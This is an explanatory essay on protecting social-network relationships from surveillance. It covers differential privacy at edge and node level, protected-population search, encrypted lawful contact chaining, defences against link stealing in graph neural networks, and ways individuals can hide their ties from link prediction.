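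Keeping databases separate stops one organisation from using records that another collected for a different purpose, but a later government can undo the separation. The US refugee office needs sponsors' addresses to place children safely. When the second Trump administration dropped the rule against sharing those addresses with ICE, the office could pass on the ones it had. Deleting them would have been harder to reverse, but the office can't check on a child whose address it has deleted.

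Phone records are already partly separated, because each company holds only its own customers' calls, but this hides less than one might expect. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, point out that a company can trace every path of up to two hops between its own customers. If two of them both call a woman who uses another company, both calls are in its records. The company cannot trace a three-hop path if the two people in the middle both use other companies.

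### Hiding one edge or a whole person

An organisation may want to publish statistics about a network without exposing the people in it. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that one person's or one edge's data barely changes what a system outputs. A program A satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring graphs G and G′ and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

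The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, the data can make any given result at most 11 percent more likely, and if ε is 1, at most 2.7 times as likely. Programs usually provide this guarantee by adding random noise to their answers.

Two graphs are neighbours under *edge-level* privacy if they differ by one edge, and under *node-level* privacy if they differ by one person and all of that person's edges.

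Suppose Anna has 40 contacts, 30 of whom belong to a banned church. An agency wants to publish the number of church members among her contacts with ε set to 1. Adding or removing one edge changes this count by at most 1, so edge-level privacy needs noise with an average size of 1. The published number will be within 3 of the truth 95 percent of the time. Readers can't be sure whether any particular church member knows Anna, but they learn that most of her contacts belong to the church.

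To hide all her contacts, the noise has to cover every possible answer from 0 to 40. Its average size is then 40, which is larger than the count itself, so the published number is useless. The edge-level guarantee technically extends to all 40 edges together, but the limit becomes e⁴⁰, about 2 followed by 17 zeros, which is too high to protect anything.

Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues explain in *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026) that node-level privacy comes closer to what people mean by protecting someone's data. It is hard to achieve because the noise has to be large enough to hide even a person with thousands of contacts. The usual remedy is to cap the number of contacts counted for each person.

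Choosing which edges to ignore can itself expose someone. Suppose six people are connected in a line, and a program may keep only one edge per person. Working from left to right, it keeps the edges 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. If a newcomer joins at the left end, it keeps newcomer–1, 2–3 and 4–5 instead. Adding one person changes every edge in the result, so a little noise would not hide her.

Aden-Ali and colleagues solve this by giving each person a slightly different, random cap, so that a newcomer mostly affects the edges of her direct contacts. Their method also works on networks with hubs, because it keeps some of each hub's edges, while an earlier method gives no answer if too many people exceed the cap. It still loses some accuracy, because stronger privacy requires more slack above the intended cap, and therefore more noise.

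Other recent work describes similar drawbacks. According to *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026), general methods that trim a network in advance give poor accuracy when the cap is very low. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to release private graphs, describes a node-level method that must add many false edges. These may be harmless in a study of disease spread, but if police use the released graph, each one could lead them to an innocent person's home.

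Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. Braun's finding that more Jews evaded deportation near minority churches would hardly change if one family were missing from the data, so a differentially private analysis could still report it. Differential privacy is a poor fit for the question a hunter most wants answered, which is who is connected to a particular person. A program that guesses real connections more accurately exposes more of them, and *EdgeRefine* (2026), which proposes an edge-level defence, acknowledges that link prediction "fundamentally conflicts" with protecting edges.

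### Searching for some people and protecting the rest

Intelligence agencies want to know who is connected to a suspect, and they may argue that they need the whole network to find out. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016) cite a US National Academies study that found no technological alternative yet to bulk collection in counterterrorism. They therefore ask what privacy an agency could still offer if it kept the data.

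They divide the population into targeted people, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, and everyone else, whom they call protected. The agency can see every connection in the network, but it has to investigate a person to learn which group they belong to, and it can investigate only a limited number of people. It then acts against the targeted people it has confirmed.

Arresting a target can expose a protected person. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of someone with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to two people about it, an uncle who specialises in the disease and a small-town doctor. If police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, the neighbours may wonder what connected them and work out who is ill.

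Kearns and colleagues guarantee that if any one protected person had completely different contacts, the probability of any given list of confirmed targets would change by a factor of at most e^ε. This node-level privacy covers only protected people and doesn't hide who is targeted or the links between targeted people.

Their program starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of every new target it confirms. It adds no noise at this stage, because it will eventually confirm the same connected group of targets whatever contacts the protected people have. To find a separate group, it scores everyone it has not yet investigated by how close they are to the confirmed targets, adds random noise to the scores, and works down the list until it finds another target. Each group after the first adds ε to the privacy loss, for a total of (k − 1) × ε across k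 groups.

The researchers tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and on a larger network of scientific co-authors. They created artificial targets by simulating something that spreads through the network. They measured closeness by counting common neighbours and set ε to 0.05 per new group. At that setting, a search that finds 14 groups can make any given result at most e^0.65 (about 1.9) times as likely.

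When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search with the same number of investigations. The gap was larger when the targets formed several medium-sized groups, because the noise led the private search to investigate more people who weren't targets. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets, and the private one found slightly fewer. People hiding in scattered homes would probably resemble this last case.

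The guarantee covers only what the list of confirmed targets reveals. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could achieve perfect privacy, with ε at zero, by investigating everybody, because then it wouldn't need the network. A government that searched every home would therefore meet their definition. They treat the investigations as a separate loss of privacy, which they call intrusion, and accept that their method can increase it.

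They also assume that investigations are secret and never wrong. But an investigation is no longer secret once officers question a woman's neighbours. In Chicago, police visits to Robert McDaniel made his neighbours suspect him of informing.

The most important assumption for helpers is that the agency correctly decides who is protected. If the agency counts hosts as targets, they get no guarantee. The method also treats a person's status as a target as fixed and separate from their connections, and the researchers leave open what happens when that status depends on private data. Sheltering a fugitive is such a case, because a person is a host only through her connection to him.

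### Opening only the names on two lists

The agency in that design sees everyone's connections. In a second paper, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, describe a search in which the phone companies keep the records and the agencies see only encrypted phone numbers. It needs several agencies, each with its own key. They first agree on a warrant, which names a starting phone number, a maximum number of hops and a cap on contacts. The search then works as follows:

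1. The agencies send the starting number to its phone company. The company ignores any request that all the agencies haven't signed.
2. The company returns the number, encrypted so that the agencies can read it only by using all their keys together. It also returns the number's contacts, each encrypted so that only that contact's own phone company can read it.
3. The agencies pass each encrypted contact to the right company, and the number of remaining hops falls by one. At zero, companies stop returning contacts.
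4. If a number has more contacts than the cap allows, the agencies discard its contacts but keep the number itself. The cap doesn't apply to the starting number.

In the case of the man hiding in his friend's spare room, a two-hop search would give the agencies eight encrypted numbers, including his own. They would know which company served each number, and that three were one hop away and four were two, but not whose numbers they were. A variant in the longer paper hides the companies too. If the dentist's number had 400 contacts and the cap was 100, the other patients would not be on the list unless the search reached them through someone else.

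To get any names, the agencies compare this list with another encrypted list and decrypt only the numbers that appear on both. If the overlap is larger than expected, any one agency can delete its key before the others see any names. The FBI once made the same kind of comparison without encryption. It obtained records of about 150,000 phone users who had been near three robbed banks, and found that only one phone had been near each bank at the right time. The phone's owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders.

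Encrypted searches can finish in minutes. Segal and colleagues tested the search on data from a Slovakian social network with 1.6 million users, using three simulated agencies and four simulated phone companies. Collecting 27,338 encrypted numbers, about as many as a three-hop search would reach if everyone had 30 contacts, took under two minutes. Comparing lists with 150,000 entries in total took 10.5 minutes. An agency therefore can't easily argue that protecting bystanders would delay an urgent case.

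The hop limit and the cap work only if at least one agency refuses to sign requests that go beyond the warrant. The design also assumes that no phone company secretly helps an agency. Even then, it protects bystanders but not helpers. Suppose the second list contains the phones that were near a railway station on the night the man disappeared. If the friend met him there, hers may be the only name the agencies decrypt. They never learn about the hairdresser or the dentist's other patient, which is good for those two people but also saves the police from wasting time on them.

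Segal and colleagues argue that the search amounts to "suspicion by association" rather than guilt by association, and that agencies must delete the data of contacts they clear. Encryption can't enforce that deletion once an agency has read a contact's name.

### Making graph neural networks leak less

Link stealing can expose connections even if an organisation never shares its graph, because a graph neural network tends to give connected people similar outputs. *GRID* defends against this by changing the outputs so that those of two connected people are no more alike than those of two people three hops apart. It changes the outputs for only a subset of people, chosen to cover the connections most likely to leak, which saves time and keeps the changes from cancelling out.

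The table gives the percentage of pairs that three kinds of attack classified correctly across five graphs of citations or chemical data. Guessing would classify 50 percent correctly.

| What the attacker has | Without *GRID* | With *GRID* |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 74–87 | 58–66 |
| Outputs and a similar graph | 69–90 | 53–68 |
| Outputs, attributes and some known edges | 82–94 | 65–70 |

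These results use the recommended amount of noise. The attacks fell to about the level of guessing only when the noise was more than doubled. *GRID* also did less well against attackers who add their own fake accounts to the network. These attackers still found 63 to 84 percent of the connections, though 36 to 46 percent of the pairs they flagged were not connected.

*GRID* never changes a model's predicted category, so accuracy stays the same, but it makes the confidence scores less reliable and therefore less useful. At the recommended setting, a 3 percent estimate that an account is fake could become 23 percent. The model would still label the account genuine, but a company that checks every account above 20 percent would waste time on it.

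*GRID* supports its privacy claims with test results, not a mathematical guarantee. Differentially private training provides a guarantee but reduces accuracy more. In *GRID*'s tests, the accuracy of a leading method of this kind fell to 60 percent at the strongest setting. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* found that random changes to the edges weakened link inference but made the model noticeably less useful. *Adversarial Signed Graph Learning with Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies networks with friendly and hostile ties, reports that its private models held link stealing to an AUC of about 0.50 in most cases, though the attacks did better at weaker privacy settings.

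Protecting individual links between people may not hide the overall structure of a network, such as which people form a close community. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole graphs from a model's outputs, and their strongest attack recovered one graph completely. The attacker knew who was in the graph and roughly how many links it had. Six defences that protect individual links either failed to stop such attacks or badly reduced the model's accuracy.

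Fu and colleagues propose training the model on an invented graph that contains none of the real edges but leads to similar predictions. They report much less leakage and an accuracy loss of at most 0.1 percent. This is a very good result, but the basic version has no formal guarantee. The organisation also still needs the real graph to build the invented one.

### Can people hide their own ties?

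All these defences depend on whoever holds the data. In *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied what a person can do herself to make her undeclared relationships harder for a program to guess. They proved that finding the best set of changes is computationally intractable in general, but simple rules of thumb still helped. In a phone network of 248,763 people, avoiding contact with five carefully chosen people could make some relationships harder to predict, while adding new contacts had a negligible effect.

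Random changes to a network can increase exposure. In the earlier example, A and B share two of the five people they know between them, which gives a Jaccard score of 2/5. If A cuts off somebody B doesn't know, the score rises to 2/4, which makes the hidden tie easier to infer.

Waniek and colleagues found that hiding a relationship is harder in large networks where each person has few contacts, as in most phone records. It also requires knowing the other person's contacts. It fails if the searcher has kept older records, unless the person hiding the relationship avoided the revealing contacts from the start. Cutting off friends may also be a bad idea for a woman who relies on them to bring food for the person she is sheltering.

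The research can also help criminals. Investigators use link prediction to look for hidden ties between terrorists or mafia members, who could use the same findings to conceal those ties. Waniek and colleagues reasonably present their work as a way for the public to protect its privacy, but the method works equally well for someone sheltering a target and for a drug trafficker.

### When the data holder is the persecutor

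Most of these protections fail if the organisation that holds the data is the one hunting people. Adding noise to published statistics or a GNN's outputs doesn't stop a government that has the original graph. The protected-population search fails because the persecutor decides who is protected. The protection in contact chaining fails if every agency obeys the same ruler, because agencies acting together could decrypt everything, as Segal and colleagues accept. Keeping databases separate fails when someone has the power to merge them, and a persecutor's promise to delete records is worthless.

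A persecutor can't obtain records that nobody collected, or that a company fully deleted before the persecutor asked for them. A new government can order companies to start keeping everything, but it can't recover records of earlier calls that were never kept or had been deleted.

People can also add noise before their data leaves their phones, so that the data holder never has the true graph. One method is *randomised response*, in which the phone sometimes gives the wrong answer about whether its owner knows somebody. With ε at 1, it does so 27 percent of the time.

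In a town of 1,000 people, a woman with 40 contacts would then appear to have about 287, of whom 29 would be real. Anyone on her list would have a 10 percent chance of being a real contact, compared with 4 percent for a random resident. This protects her fairly well, but it makes the data nearly useless for anything that depends on individual connections. A persecutor who doesn't mind false accusations might also still use the list.

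With ε at 5, the phone would report about 46 contacts, and 40 of them would be real. Both versions satisfy differential privacy, so a government or company that claims to use it promises very little unless it also publishes its ε.
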